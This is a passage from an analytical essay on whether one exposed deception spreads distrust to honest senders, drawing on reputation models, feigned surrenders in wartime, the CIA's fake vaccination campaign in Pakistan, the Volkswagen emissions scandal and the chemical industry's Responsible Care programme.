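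The newcomers had no part in the original cheating, but they face eleven rounds of suspicion whatever they do. Suppose that cheating gains 0.2 a round, being trusted is worth an extra 1, and each future round counts for about 15% less than the one before. Over those eleven rounds, a new opportunist gains about 1.1 by cheating and risks later trust worth at most 0.6. The opportunist therefore cheats, the share of cheats does not fall, and the next newcomers face the same choice.

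A one-round crackdown also fails with these numbers. It makes cheating unprofitable while it lasts, but the next newcomers can still expect about ten more rounds of suspicion. Tirole concludes that society needs a minimum number of rounds without corruption to escape, though he presents this as an example, not a general law.

His model is the best support for the fourth premise of the strong claim, that honest signalling declines once it stops earning trust. It offers less support for the idea that one liar can start this decline, because in his version every opportunist cheats in the same round. The damage also lasts only because employers cannot distinguish newcomers from workers who were there when the cheating happened. If newcomers could prove when they arrived, they could build their own reputations from the start.

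A group that can expel its members can also use that threat to protect its reputation. In a second version of the model, customers see only the average quality of a firm's products, while the firm sometimes catches individual workers who produce bad ones. A good reputation makes jobs there valuable, so the threat of dismissal keeps opportunists honest. Workers in a firm with a bad reputation have less to lose, so the threat is weaker. Tirole argues that such a firm may never recover if it dismisses only the workers it catches. Its only chance may be to replace everyone, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

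### One soldier's trick or an army's policy

A soldier who feigns surrender may be acting alone or following orders. The difference matters to the enemy because an order applies to the whole army, while one soldier's own decision is little evidence of what others will do.

It also affects how far captors can rely on their experience. The experienced captor's 100 cases are a good guide only if the enemy still behaves as it did before. If the captor suspects a new policy and counts each old case as a tenth of a case, the 100 cases count as only 10. The captor's belief becomes Beta(0.1, 9.9), the inexperienced captor's starting point, and one false surrender is then enough to make the captor refuse surrenders.

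Morrow uses "noise" to mean the difficulty of judging what the other side is doing. If many soldiers break the rules, the enemy may be unable to tell whether they are undisciplined or following a policy. If the violations are individual crimes, the enemy should press the other government to train and discipline its troops, but if they are deliberate policy, it should change its own policy in return.

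Armies mainly enforce the laws of war through reciprocity, which is dangerous because they cannot always tell whether a violation was one soldier's crime or enemy policy. If an army retaliates heavily for one soldier's crime, the enemy may see this as a new violation and retaliate in turn, starting an escalation that neither side wanted. If the army does nothing, the enemy's commanders have little reason to control their troops. Morrow concludes that reciprocity can still work, but never perfectly.

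He compares the problem to a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production but can see only the market price. When the price falls, they cannot tell whether someone has cheated or demand has dropped. If they respond to every fall by producing more, the agreement will collapse even if nobody cheated.

Morrow argues that the best response in such cases is to agree in advance on a clear line between minor and serious violations. Each side then ignores minor violations and punishes serious ones, sometimes more severely than the violation seems to deserve, because many others go unpunished. This advice is easier for governments to follow than for soldiers, because a soldier who faces the next white flag still risks death even if the government treats one false flag as a minor incident.

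Another remedy is for each army to punish its own offenders. Morrow borrows this idea from research on ethnic conflict, which found that violence is less likely to spread when each group disciplines its own members. The group usually knows better than outsiders who is guilty, and it can punish the culprit without harming innocent people. An army that publicly punishes a soldier for feigning surrender also gives the enemy evidence that the trick was not army policy.

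Armies may not think this is worth the trouble. In Morrow's model of military discipline, commanders choose how closely to watch their troops, and they use up resources both on monitoring and on each soldier they punish. When detection takes few resources, they watch closely enough to deter every violation. When it takes more than a certain amount, they do not watch at all. Real armies fall somewhere between these extremes, but the model helps explain why violations that are hard to detect often go unpunished. Soldiers are also reluctant to report their comrades.

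Neutral observers can reduce noise in prison camps, where the Geneva Conventions allow neutral states known as protecting powers, or the Red Cross in their place, to visit and report on conditions. Morrow doubts that observers could do the same on a battlefield, where too much happens at once and they would be in danger. The best checks therefore start after prisoners reach a camp, but their greatest risk of being killed comes earlier, between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines.

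A public commitment before the war can also help an enemy judge what to expect. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but that ratification made no difference to other states' behaviour. Ratification was therefore a useful sign of how a democracy would behave, but almost worthless for predicting the conduct of other states. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified, perhaps because each had a clearer idea of what counted as a violation.

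### When a single deception spreads

Five conditions make one exposed deception more likely to harm honest senders. Not all of them have to be present. If a mistake would do very serious harm, one deception can reduce trust even among receivers with long experience. However, a reliable check can protect honest senders even if all senders look alike.

- **Thin experience.** Receivers have seen few signals of the same kind, or suspect that older cases no longer apply. For a captor who expects 1% of surrenders to be false and faces a cost of 10, one trick is enough only if the belief has the weight of about 11 cases or fewer.
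- **High cost of error.** At a cost of 50, one trick is enough even if the same belief has the weight of about 100 cases.
- **Indistinguishable senders.** Receivers cannot tell the deceiver from the others, or have reason to think that they all behave alike. Newcomers may then inherit suspicion for things that happened before they arrived.
- **No quick check.** Suppose that a captor who expects 10% of surrenders to be false can search people from a safe distance, and that the search exposes four out of five tricks without ever misjudging an honest person. Only about 2% of those who pass would be deceivers, and the captor could accept them. A check that takes months is no help to someone who has to decide in seconds.
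- **No visible punishment.** If the deceiver's own side does nothing, or acts in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it disapproved of the deception or ordered it. Punishment also has to be costly enough to the deceiver that the next person tempted to try the same trick expects to lose by it.

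## What followed feigned surrenders in war

If the strong claim is true, troops should be slower to believe the next surrender after a false one (premise 2), and some enemies who sincerely want to give up should then die or miss their chance to become prisoners (premise 3). Testing this against military history requires knowing both what the troops thought had happened and what they did when the next white flag appeared, and few records cover both. Those from the Gulf War, Guadalcanal and the trenches of the First World War come closest. Statistics on a century of wars provide a broader but less precise check.

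### Khafji, 1991

In the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, which began nearly four weeks before the Coalition's ground offensive against Iraq, some Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept their surrender, other Iraqis opened fire from buildings on both sides of the street. In the same battle, an Iraqi officer walked towards Coalition troops with his hands up. Once he was close, he drew a pistol from his boot and fired. He died in the fighting that followed. Both accounts come from the US Defense Department's report on the war, which the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* reprints.

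These were plainly feigned surrenders, unlike the reversed turrets in the same battle. The department wrote that they "necessarily" made Coalition forces more cautious once the ground offensive began. That fits premise 2, but the department did not say whether cautious troops took more precautions before accepting a surrender or fired sooner.

The case gives little support to premise 3. Coalition forces took tens of thousands of prisoners in a ground offensive of about four days. In the passage that the ICRC uses for teaching, the department cited this large number as evidence that Coalition troops had continued to accept genuine surrenders. It also concluded that the few acts of perfidy had no major effect on how the Coalition planned or carried out its operations.

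The department was defending its own side's conduct, and a count of prisoners leaves out anyone who tried to surrender and failed. But even if nervous troops missed or refused some surrenders, Khafji would not be the only possible reason. Commanders wanted the assault on the Iraqi front line to be as fast and violent as possible, because they feared chemical weapons and did not know how hard the Iraqis would fight.

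The captor's calculation helps explain why surrender survived. Suppose that 20,000 Iraqis surrendered sincerely and 20 did so falsely, which is ten times the number of incidents the department described. About 0.1% of surrenders would then be false. At that rate, captors who thought only of personal risk would refuse surrenders only if a false one harmed them more than 1,000 times as much as a real one benefited them. Soldiers could not have known the rate when the offensive began, but they soon saw hundreds of Iraqis give up peacefully, and their commanders wanted prisoners.

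The department found no sign that Iraq's leaders had ordered the tricks. If the troops had believed this at the time, they would have had a reason not to blame every Iraqi. But the department made this finding after the war, so it does not show what soldiers thought in February 1991.

### The Goettge patrol and the Pacific

In August 1942, American troops on Guadalcanal suffered a disaster that looked like treachery but probably was not. *The Guadalcanal Campaign* (Zimmerman, 1949), the Marine Corps' official history of the battle, reconstructs what happened.

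Shortly after landing on the island, the Marines captured a Japanese naval warrant officer. He was reluctant to talk, but after much questioning he agreed that some of his comrades to the west might be willing to surrender. On 12 August, a patrol reported a white flag in the same area. The Marines were already planning to land a reconnaissance party there in daylight, with enough strength to fight.

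Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge, the division's intelligence officer, took over the plan. He believed that starving, disorganised Japanese were wandering in the jungle and that the Marines should help them to surrender. He therefore brought a surgeon, an officer who spoke Japanese and a large part of one regiment's intelligence section, which left the party of 25 less able to fight. His changes also delayed the patrol by almost twelve hours. The men landed in the dark, on the stretch of coast that colleagues had warned Goettge to avoid. Japanese troops opened fire with rifles and machine guns as the men moved inland. The only survivors were three men whom the patrol had sent back to report.

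Zimmerman thinks the white flag was probably an ordinary Japanese flag, too far away for the observers to see its red centre. He sees no reason to doubt the prisoner's sincerity, and adds that no document from the campaign records a prisoner trying to deceive the Marines. Whyte, who served on the island as a battalion intelligence officer, also thought the man had probably told the truth as far as he knew it. The prisoner died with the patrol. Zimmerman blames the disaster on faulty planning. In both accounts, no Japanese soldier invited the patrol forward, so there was no feigned surrender for the Marines to avenge.

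Even a mistaken belief in treachery could have made the Marines refuse later surrenders. In a short popular article, Wukovits writes that the Marines' angry reaction to the slaughter, and the Japanese response, led both sides to give little quarter. He gives no example of Marines refusing a surrender because of what happened to the patrol.

Whyte's memoir points to a smaller effect. The Marines went on taking prisoners and held them in an enclosure, where the guard gave them so much freedom that one woke Whyte to collect his laundry. Whyte says the Marines generally treated prisoners kindly but occasionally shot them. He attributes the shootings to troops from the rear who wanted to look brave, and doesn't mention Goettge. His account is one officer's recollection of his own side, and it covers men who had already survived capture.

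The Marines soon had better reasons for distrust. Whyte summarises an intelligence report of 6 September 1942, which described Japanese soldiers who lay among their casualties, pretended to be dead and threw grenades at Marines who came near. Morrow adds that Japanese soldiers sometimes used a white flag to lure Americans into the open, and that American soldiers and marines responded by ignoring white flags and no longer taking Japanese prisoners. That is too sweeping for Guadalcanal, where Whyte records that prisoners were taken, but Morrow's account suggests that repeated tricks did more damage to trust than one disastrous patrol.

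The number of Japanese prisoners was also low because many soldiers did not try to surrender. Whyte recalls numerous suicides when capture was near, and prisoners in shock who begged with gestures for the Marines to kill them. The low number is therefore poor evidence of how often Americans refused surrenders.

Hatred mattered too. Wukovits draws on *War Without Mercy* (1986), in which the historian John Dower examines racial hatred on both sides of the Pacific war. Japan had also declined to ratify the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, and Morrow treats this as an early sign of how badly it would treat its captives. American troops who knew of such treatment had a motive for revenge even if they had never seen a feigned surrender.

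Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, that the Allies were less willing to take prisoners in the Pacific than in Europe, although they were bound by the same treaties in both. German troops also violated protections. According to Morrow, they attacked American medics so often that the medics began to carry weapons, which the rules did not allow. Americans still took German prisoners, so enemy violations alone did not decide whether surrender worked. But attacking medics is different from faking a surrender, and the two theatres also differed in racial attitudes, the enemy's doctrine and its treatment of captured Americans. The comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

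### The Western Front, 1914–1918

British troops were talking about white-flag tricks within weeks of the start of the First World War. By 23 September 1914, a sergeant was writing in his diary of "the old white flag trick". In November, a German at the wire in front of the Royal Irish Rifles dropped his wire cutters and made a friendly gesture, meaning to surrender. A soldier shot him and justified it by citing a white-flag incident from some weeks before. If that was his real reason, the earlier incident led him to distrust and kill a man who had nothing to do with it.

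*The Politics of Surrender* (Cook, 2006), the fullest study of the Canadian evidence, draws on letters, diaries, memoirs, battle reports and interviews that a broadcaster recorded with veterans in the 1960s. Cook writes that British officers still remembered false surrenders from the South African War of 1899–1902, and that the army warned its soldiers about them. He considers a fake surrender the most dangerous gamble on the Western Front. If it succeeded, the captors probably died, and if it failed, the deceivers could expect no mercy. Either way, he argues, it "muddied the waters for succeeding prisoners".

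Two of his examples come from the last months of the war. On 8 August 1918, at the start of the Battle of Amiens, Germans in one trench waved white flags and then fired on the Canadians who came forward. When two more white flags went up soon after the fight resumed, the Canadians ignored them and killed almost the whole garrison. They had good reason to distrust that garrison, so the incident shows only that deceivers lose their own credibility. The Allies took thousands of prisoners elsewhere on the battlefield that day.

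The second example, at Cagnicourt on 2 September, is closer to what the strong claim predicts. The last two men of a German machine-gun crew offered to surrender, and Lieutenant A. L. McLean went over to accept. The Germans shot him dead at point-blank range. His men bayoneted the crew, then killed another group of Germans who were trying to surrender and had no connection with the trick. Cook thinks the second group would probably have lived if the machine-gunners had kept to the rules.

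The Canadians may have killed the second group of Germans out of revenge rather than distrust. They had just seen the enemy kill a respected officer, and soldiers on both sides often showed no mercy after losing a comrade. A captor who only fears another trick can take precautions, but one who wants revenge may kill people who are obviously harmless. The sources do not record whether McLean's men thought the second group was dangerous. If they did, a way to check that the Germans were unarmed would have reassured them, but it would not have calmed men who wanted revenge.

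The Amiens case has a similar problem, because the troops may have been reluctant to take prisoners before they saw any white flag. They belonged to the 3rd Canadian Brigade, whose commander, George Tuxford, had told them to use "Llandovery Castle" as their battle cry. This was the name of a Canadian hospital ship that a German submarine had sunk six weeks earlier.

McLean's battalion belonged to the same brigade. Less than four weeks after Amiens, he was still willing to leave cover to accept a surrender. He may not have heard about the earlier trick, but it had clearly not stopped the brigade from accepting surrenders.

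#### Motive and excuse

British and Canadian soldiers who killed prisoners or men trying to surrender gave four main reasons. The most common was revenge, especially among ordinary soldiers. The others were the trouble of guarding and feeding prisoners, fear for their own safety, and orders meant to make them more aggressive. False surrenders relate mostly to the fear for safety, though they could also provoke revenge.

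Many killings of surrendering soldiers had nothing to do with a false white flag. Cook quotes a Canadian platoon officer at Vimy who told his men to take no prisoners because "they will just eat your rations". According to an official report on a trench raid in February 1917, the raiders killed a group of Germans partly because the high trench wall made it hard to lead them away. Soldiers with motives like these could find it useful to claim that the enemy had faked a surrender, since fear of a trick was easier to defend than inconvenience or anger.

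Army orders made the excuse easier to use. Shortly before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, Lieutenant-General Launcelot Kiggell, chief of staff to the British commander, told all troops to keep fighting until it was beyond doubt that the enemy had given up. Cook follows the historian John Hussey in reading this as a warning about treachery, not an order to kill. The army repeated the wording in a training manual in January 1918. Its experience of false surrenders had led it to adopt a general rule that every German who tried to surrender had to prove he meant it, so a soldier who refused a sincere surrender could say afterwards that the man had not proved it.

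Sometimes troops could not have known whether they had been tricked. Private T. G. Caunt recalled that on the Somme, the Canadians sent German prisoners to the rear without guards, and the prisoners picked up discarded weapons and fired at the Canadians from behind. His colonel then ordered "no more prisoners". Cook points out that the shots may have come from other Germans who had hidden while the first wave passed, a normal German tactic at the time. If so, the colonel punished later prisoners for something the earlier ones had not done.

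A false story could have the same effect as a real incident. After the fighting at Ypres in 1915, Canadians widely believed that Germans had crucified one of their soldiers. Sir Arthur Currie, who later commanded the Canadian Corps, investigated and concluded that the story was untrue, and Cook finds no evidence for it. Canadians still used it to justify showing no mercy. Premise 2 refers to an exposed false signal, but this case suggests that a false accusation can do the same harm if troops believe it.

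#### Who paid for it

Some British soldiers distinguished between German troops, hating Prussians most and thinking Saxons more humane. The Christmas truce of 1914 was most successful where the British faced Saxon regiments. In principle, soldiers who made such distinctions could have blamed only the units responsible for feigned surrenders.

At Fresnoy in May 1917, the 25th Canadian Battalion retook a trench and found that Germans had tied up its wounded and shot them in the head. The Germans then holding the trench said the Prussian Guards had done it. The Canadians began to execute these Germans anyway, and when an officer tried to intervene, a sergeant told him to mind his own business. The Germans may have been telling the truth, but they could not prove it to people who were already angry.

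Cook describes a cycle in which the Canadians' fierce reputation led some Germans to attack or execute captured Canadians, which provoked new reprisals. In 1918 a German colonel beat a captured Canadian, Fred Hamilton, and threatened him with death, complaining that Canadians took no prisoners and killed the wounded.

Killing a person who surrenders can also discourage those behind him. Captain George McKean had persuaded Germans in a dugout to come out when another Canadian shot the first man on the steps. McKean shouted at the soldier that they would never get the rest out now. His remark supports premise 4, the decline of honest signalling, but it was a prediction, and it concerned the effect of a captor's crime rather than a false surrender.

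Surrender still worked for many soldiers. Cook counts at least 42,000 Germans captured by the Canadians, and British forces as a whole took around 500,000. Nobody knows how many others tried to surrender and failed, because the armies counted them among the battle dead. Cook cites the historian Richard Holmes's estimate that a soldier who tried to surrender had no better than an even chance of reaching the rear alive. The estimate includes deaths from shellfire on the way, and Cook accepts that nobody can check it.

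### A century of wars

Individual incidents may be unusual, so it helps to look at how armies behaved across many wars. Morrow and Jo (2006) introduced a dataset of 20th-century wars between states. For each pair of enemies, they judged how well each side followed the rules on nine issues, including prisoners, the wounded, civilians and chemical weapons. One case is how France treated German prisoners in the First World War.

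The researchers scored the seriousness and frequency of each side's violations, and Morrow combined these scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases for which he had direct evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none. Compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians and second worst on the treatment of prisoners of war. Morrow attributes the poor record on prisoners to the fact that any armed soldier can kill a person who surrenders, whereas soldiers can use chemical weapons only if their commanders supply them.

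He then compared how the two sides in each pair treated each other, counting each pair once from each side. Both sides had the same level of compliance in 580 of the 1,066 entries (54%), and they differed by more than one level in only 76 (7%). Armies that suffer many violations therefore tend to commit many. Morrow warns that this "is not a tit-for-tat process", because responses often do not match the violations that provoke them.

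Warring sides rarely stayed humane when their enemy did not. Morrow looked for cases in which one side complied well with the laws of war while the other frequently committed serious violations. In most of them, the side that complied had little ability to retaliate. He found only seven in which a side seemed to have chosen restraint, and all seven concerned the treatment of the wounded.

In another test, Morrow checked whether armies that suffered unusually bad violations on one issue behaved unusually badly on others. They should have if one act of perfidy often damaged humanitarian dealings in general, as Watts claims it can. Morrow compared 28 combinations of issues and found five correlations that passed a loose statistical test, two of them in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about three. He concludes that the laws of war may contain "firewalls" that stop the breakdown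 of one rule from spreading to the rest, though he calls the evidence weak. On this view, troops who stop trusting white flags may still respect hospitals.

The data give less support to Morrow's idea that clear legal lines make rules easier to enforce by retaliation. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones. But only ten of these violations were doubtful, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

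The data's main weakness for studying feigned surrender is that feigned surrender is not one of the nine issues. Each score also covers a whole war, so the data can show that two armies both killed prisoners, but not which did so first or whether a false white flag came before the killings. Morrow would have liked a dated list of every violation and response, but says that no one could compile it because people who commit atrocities hide them and falsely accuse the enemy.

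Two armies may also behave alike without reacting to each other, since heavy fighting could make both brutal at the same time. More intense wars did have worse records. Morrow tried to correct for this with variables for intensity, relative power and type of government, and with a method that allows for each side's conduct influencing the other's. Chilton calls the book the most comprehensive study of its subject but finds its explanation of the tests "often opaque". He also doubts that the book will apply as well to future wars, because most wars are now fought within countries and almost every state has ratified the main treaties.

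### Did the false surrenders cause the refusals?

A proper test would compare units that had recently met a false surrender with similar units that had not, and count how many later surrenders each accepted. None of these sources has such counts. Historians depend heavily on the explanations of soldiers who had killed someone and wanted to justify it, and Morrow's figures are too coarse to trace the effects of a single false surrender.

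The order of events at Cagnicourt is the best available substitute. McLean was ready to accept a surrender, and soon afterwards his men were killing people who offered one. Their training, orders and general opinion of Germans cannot have changed much in between, but the enemy had used a surrender to kill their officer. It is reasonable to conclude that this led to the later killings, whether through distrust, anger or both. One trick was therefore enough to get people who surrendered honestly killed, at least when they met the same soldiers almost at once.

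The evidence for a longer-lasting effect is weaker. The soldier who shot the German with the wire cutters blamed an incident from weeks before, and Kiggell's order shows that a whole army could become more suspicious. But soldiers still accepted hundreds of thousands of surrenders despite such suspicion. Coalition troops were more cautious after Khafji, but they still took prisoners on a huge scale a month later. In the Pacific, where surrender came closest to breaking down, tricks were frequent and several other causes contributed.

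Premises 2 and 3 therefore hold for soldiers in some circumstances, but not for armies in general. None of these cases supports Watts's stronger suggestion that one act of perfidy can destroy trust permanently.

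## Measured spillovers outside combat

For some scandals outside combat, researchers can estimate spillover, the effect of one member's exposed conduct on how outsiders treat the rest of its group. They use counts from before and after the news broke, such as the number of children vaccinated or cars sold. Nobody counted how many white flags soldiers ignored after a false one.

### The false vaccination campaign in Pakistan

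By early 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of bin Laden's dead sister. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose, and it is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July.

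The CIA's vaccination ruse is the closest measured parallel to feigned surrender. Parents let vaccinators into their homes because they believe the visitors have come only to protect their children. The CIA exploited that belief to find an enemy, and the deception harmed vaccinators and children who had nothing to do with the operation.

The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. After the revelation they also accused health workers of spying, and a June 2012 edict cited Afridi as proof. A campaign of violence that began the next month killed seventy health workers.

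*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated how the news affected vaccination. The study used a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card. Most children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth, so parents of children born well before July 2011 had mostly made their decision before the news broke, while parents of children born later had not.

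Comparing only these two groups would not separate the effect of the ruse from the effects of everything else that changed in Pakistan at the time. The researchers therefore also compared districts with low and high support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election, because those parties' voters tended to sympathise with the Taliban. If vaccination fell by 2 percentage points where support was low and by 8 where it was high, researchers using this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute the extra 6 points to the ruse and the propaganda that followed.

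Vaccination fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. The version Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann published in 2022 gives the same range. For the first doses of two of the three vaccines, the fall was about 3 percentage points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls in particular. Polio cases also rose more in districts with more Islamist support.

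Parents' distrust extended beyond what they had been lied to about. As far as the researchers know, Afridi's team gave children safe vaccines and deceived parents only about its purpose, but parents in the affected districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor. Vaccination drives had not become rarer there than elsewhere, so the fall in vaccination seems to have come mainly from parents' refusals. Fear of the Taliban is a less likely explanation, because the sample left out the tribal areas with the worst violence, and the number of clashes involving the Taliban in a district explained little of the fall.

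The study's main weakness is that it cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources, rather than where they followed the mainstream media, which covered the story well. This suggests that news of the ruse was not enough by itself, and that the damage depended on people who wanted to spread the story and an audience inclined to believe them. The evidence is tentative because it comes from a survey taken in 2013, after the scandal. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think the ruse helped the Taliban by making their older claims more believable.

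The estimate also measures only differences between districts, so it would miss any fall in vaccination that all districts shared, such as one caused by parents everywhere losing a little trust. That shared fall may have been small, because in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age looked similar before and after the news. The revelation therefore did little visible damage there, despite the great damage it did elsewhere.

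The effect also weakened within about a year. The fall was smaller among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had begun to work with local religious leaders and to carry religious rulings that approved of vaccines. These changes may explain the recovery, though the researchers did not test this. The CIA's promise to stop using vaccination programmes as cover came too late to have started the recovery, since the White House announced it only after the deans of twelve public health schools had protested in January 2013.

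Other medical abuses have had longer effects. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite a study of the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. After the experiment became public, Black men near Tuskegee used formal medicine less. Watts's fear of permanent damage therefore has some basis, but the Pakistani case suggests that trust can start to return quickly when people the public already trusts vouch for those who are honest.

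### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) examined whether buyers also turned against other German carmakers. They compared the change in those companies' US sales with the change for non-German companies, and used a demand model to estimate how much less buyers valued the other German companies' cars.

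Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues found that the Volkswagen emissions scandal lowered the value buyers placed on a car from another German maker by an average of $2,057, which reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 US sales worth $5.2 billion. That figure includes sales lost because buyers turned away from diesel, so it cannot confirm the later estimate of the reputational effect alone.

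The exact size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what buyers would have done without the scandal. Some people who no longer wanted a German car also presumably bought a Japanese or American one instead, which would raise sales in the comparison group and overstate the German companies' loss. A model of demand can account for this switching, but only as well as it predicts which car a buyer would choose instead.

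Also, the companies that lost sales were probably not all honest. In 2020, Daimler, then the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to settle with the US government over emissions cheating in its own diesel cars. Buyers who became suspicious of Mercedes in 2015 had no proof, but some of their suspicion may have been justified. The study is good evidence for premise 2, that receivers discount similar signals from others, but weaker evidence for premise 3, which concerns the loss to honest senders.

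### When a scandal helps the others

A scandal can also bring a company's rivals new customers. Bachmann and colleagues found that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart gained some sales from people who no longer wanted a Volkswagen, but that these gains made up for only part of the sales the three brands lost because of the scandal.

Whether a rival gains from a scandal depends on how many buyers switch to it and how many of its own buyers leave. Suppose two carmakers sell 100 cars each, and the first loses 40 sales after a scandal. If 30 of those buyers switch to the second company and only 5 of its own buyers leave, it sells 125 cars. If buyers think the two companies are much the same, perhaps only 10 switch while 30 leave, and it sells 80. A rival therefore gains if buyers need a replacement and believe that only the first company is at fault.

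But the most obvious replacement is often the company that looks most like the guilty one. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), by the management scholars Barnett and King, collects several examples from earlier research. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than the recalling company's. A drug recall by one company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. After people died from tampered Tylenol, a painkiller, makers of over-the-counter medicines lost an estimated $4.06 billion in value. Rivals could lose value without any deception by the company at the centre, because investors needed only a reason to think that something similar could happen elsewhere or that every company would face higher costs.

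In these studies, the providers that gained most clearly were those nobody would confuse with the deceiver. In Pakistan, parents in districts with strong Islamist support turned more often to spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers when a child was ill. The share of families using a traditional birth attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points, about 11% of the average, for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The number of births in health facilities did not change, so the attendants did not clearly draw families away from those facilities. The Taliban could gain too, because people who distrust state services may rely more on groups outside the state. A group that could gain in this way has a strong reason to tell the public that all vaccinators are alike.

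### Chemical companies under one label

Honest companies that suffer from a shared reputation may try to repair it together. The US chemical industry did so after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in December 1984. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. According to industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

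In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join. It set out ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. But members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside verification of their reports, and it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade for failing to meet the requirements. A board member said the approach relied on persuasion, without the threat of punishment.

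#### Did members become cleaner?

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways a programme of this kind can fail. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may stop making an effort once they are inside (moral hazard), and companies outside may enjoy the better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

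King and Lenox looked for the first two in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They collected reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 US plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more dangerous chemicals more weight. They compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry, and each member company with non-members.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of the programme. Membership was also more likely among large companies, those with well-known names and those that concentrated on chemicals, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad image. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some of the models more slowly. King and Lenox warn that such a programme can create a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same label, outsiders find it harder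 to identify the poor performers, which can also use their membership as a defence after an accident.

The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Emissions were only one of the programme's concerns, and members could have improved more in other areas, such as accident prevention. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it.

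#### Did outsiders stop blaming everyone?

Barnett and King studied the industry's reputation instead of its pollution. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed people. For five days after each one, they measured how far the shares of other chemical companies departed from their expected value. They compared the results across three periods, and between companies that had plants in the same narrow branch of the industry as the accident and companies that did not.

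| Period | Average loss for other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the start of Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| From 1990, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period. So in the years after Bhopal, an ordinary accident could cost an uninvolved company in the same branch about as much as accidents typically cost the companies that had them. A major scandal may do some of its damage by making outsiders treat later, smaller incidents as evidence about everyone.

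Spillover declined under Responsible Care because, when a member's plant had an accident, investors no longer marked down the rest of the industry as they had before. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. The programme worked like a public good, since companies that hadn't joined also benefited.

These results seem hard to reconcile with King and Lenox's, since members gained more trust for the industry without cutting pollution any faster. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by providing information. Members opened their plants to visitors, explained their risks to local officials and helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, though he still expected accidents. Outsiders who already understand a danger learn less from an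 accident.

A less comforting explanation is that the trade association changed what the public thought without solving the underlying problem. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members this way, but fishermen who share a lake cannot, because advertising will not bring back the fish. Both explanations could be partly true. If the second is, the new trust was fragile, since it would have depended on nobody discovering how little some members had done.

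Barnett and King studied accidents, not lies. An accident can reveal a deliberate choice, such as a decision to spend too little on safety, but investors might react more strongly to proof that a company had misled them. The study also covers only one programme with one starting date, so something else that changed around 1990 could have caused part of the decline. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain it and found no sign of this. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations about profits, which are only part of what people mean by trust.

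### Similarity, outside checks and penalties

Similarity mattered in all these cases, but the similarities outsiders saw were not always related to the fault. Volkswagen's software had nothing to do with the company being German. Afridi's team and an honest vaccinator had different employers and aims, but a parent at the door could not see that. People living near a chemical plant could tell companies apart because they could observe the plant, while people further away had only the industry's name to go on. Better information can therefore limit the damage even if nobody's conduct changes.

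A shared programme complicates this because it visibly links its members. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a company in the trade association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than a similar accident at a company outside it. The programme reversed that difference. Shared membership therefore seems to have spread suspicion until members gave outsiders more reassurance, and then to have contained it.

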